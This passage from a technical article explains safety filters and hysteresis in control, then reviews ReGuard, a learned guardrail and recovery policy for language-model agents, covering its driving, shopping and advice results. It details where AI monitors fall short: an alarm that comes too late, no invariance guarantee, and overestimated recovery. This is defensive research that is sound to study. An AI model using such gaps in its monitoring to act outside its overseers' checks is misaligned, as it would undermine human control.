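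Chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, comes from the switching rule itself. If the network always outputs 1.5 and the program tests each step separately, the motor receives 1.5, −1.29, −1.22, −1.15 and then 1.5 again. The pendulum stays in the region, but the motor wears out. Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the reasons to prefer Simplex to safety filters. Whether it favors Simplex seems to depend on the details. In the pendulum example, the filter's torques changed much less from step to step, although noisy measurements could make them jump too.

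The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower energy threshold for handing control back to the network than for taking it away. If the pendulum's backup controller keeps control until the energy is below 0.08, it runs for 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, after the first refusal. The network can't control the pendulum during that time, even if its next proposal would have been harmless.

### A level set for AI agents

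Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. Blocking can be unsafe for an agent that acts in the world, since a car that stops steering may crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore applies the control engineer's test to AI agents. It replaces the energy function with a learned function and the backup controller with a learned recovery policy.

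Their function starts from a margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. Negative values mean failure. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will ever experience if it does its best to stay safe:

V(z) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ.

The safe set is the set of states where V is at least zero, so high values are safe, whereas for an energy function low values are safe. If V were exact and the world deterministic, this set would be invariant under the best policy. V would never fall from one step to the next, because it is the smallest margin over the remaining future, and removing the current step from that future cannot lower the minimum.

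The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) that Pandya and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each possible action. If the agent's proposed action has a positive estimated value, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes an action that it rates as safe. It needs no access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

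They tested it in three simulated settings. In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and the model reads a text description and chooses one of three steering commands. In the shopping task, an agent has to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. In the advice task, the guardrail writes sentences to a simulated driver, which is another language model. In one version, the driver follows advice only if it sounds urgent. The table gives the share of successful runs.

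| Task | Comparison | Success | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Shopping | Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Constant advice, ordinary driver | Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Constant advice, driver who heeds only urgency | Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 42.9% | 53.3% |
| Advice when needed, ordinary driver | Driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
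| Advice when needed, driver who heeds only urgency | Driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

In the driving task, a guardrail that saw the true positions instead of text succeeded in 85.2 per cent of runs, and ReGuard came close to that. The shopping result is much weaker evidence, because it covers only eight starting carts and the gain is two carts. GPT-4o also did equally well there without training. The advice results mainly test the wording of the advice, because the guardrail's prompt already contained the correct steering command.

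A monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for its recovery policy to prevent the failure. Pandya and colleagues trained a conventional monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9 per cent of driving runs when it was always in control. Together they did not substantially improve on the unprotected agents, because the monitor raised the alarm only when a crash was one step away and the policy could no longer prevent it. The monitor treated every state within the limits as safe, a mistake that the invariance proof rules out for V(c).

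ReGuard has no such proof, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge, and it lacks several things the proof would require. The theorem applies only to a state that determines what happens next. ReGuard's state is an encoding of recent text. Pandya and colleagues note that one encoding may correspond to several world states, but they treat it as one estimate for simplicity. If the agent can recover from one of those states but not from another, no function of the encoding can be right about both.

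The theorem also requires an inequality to hold at every state in the region. Training reduces the value function's errors on the transitions the simulator produces, and nobody has bounded the errors elsewhere. The methods that prove a decrease between grid points or across whole boxes need equations for the dynamics, and no such equations exist for a web page or a human driver.

Finally, V(c) comes with a backup controller that provably keeps the system in the region from any state inside it. ReGuard's monitor, by contrast, overestimates what its recovery policy can do. It rejected only 56 per cent of the driving actions from which that policy would fail to recover. It would allow the rest, and the run would then end in failure even with the guardrail in control.

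Discounting adds a smaller error in the shopping task, as it does in Lyapunov density models. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −1, the function would classify states 69 or more steps before the failure as safe. Shopping runs are far too short for this to happen, but it could happen in a longer task. The driving version also requires the car to reach a target, and there discounting makes the values more cautious.

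Pandya and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out test runs, could provide a guarantee after training. The guarantee would put an upper bound on the probability of failure under conditions like those of the test runs, whereas invariance covers every trajectory that starts in the region.
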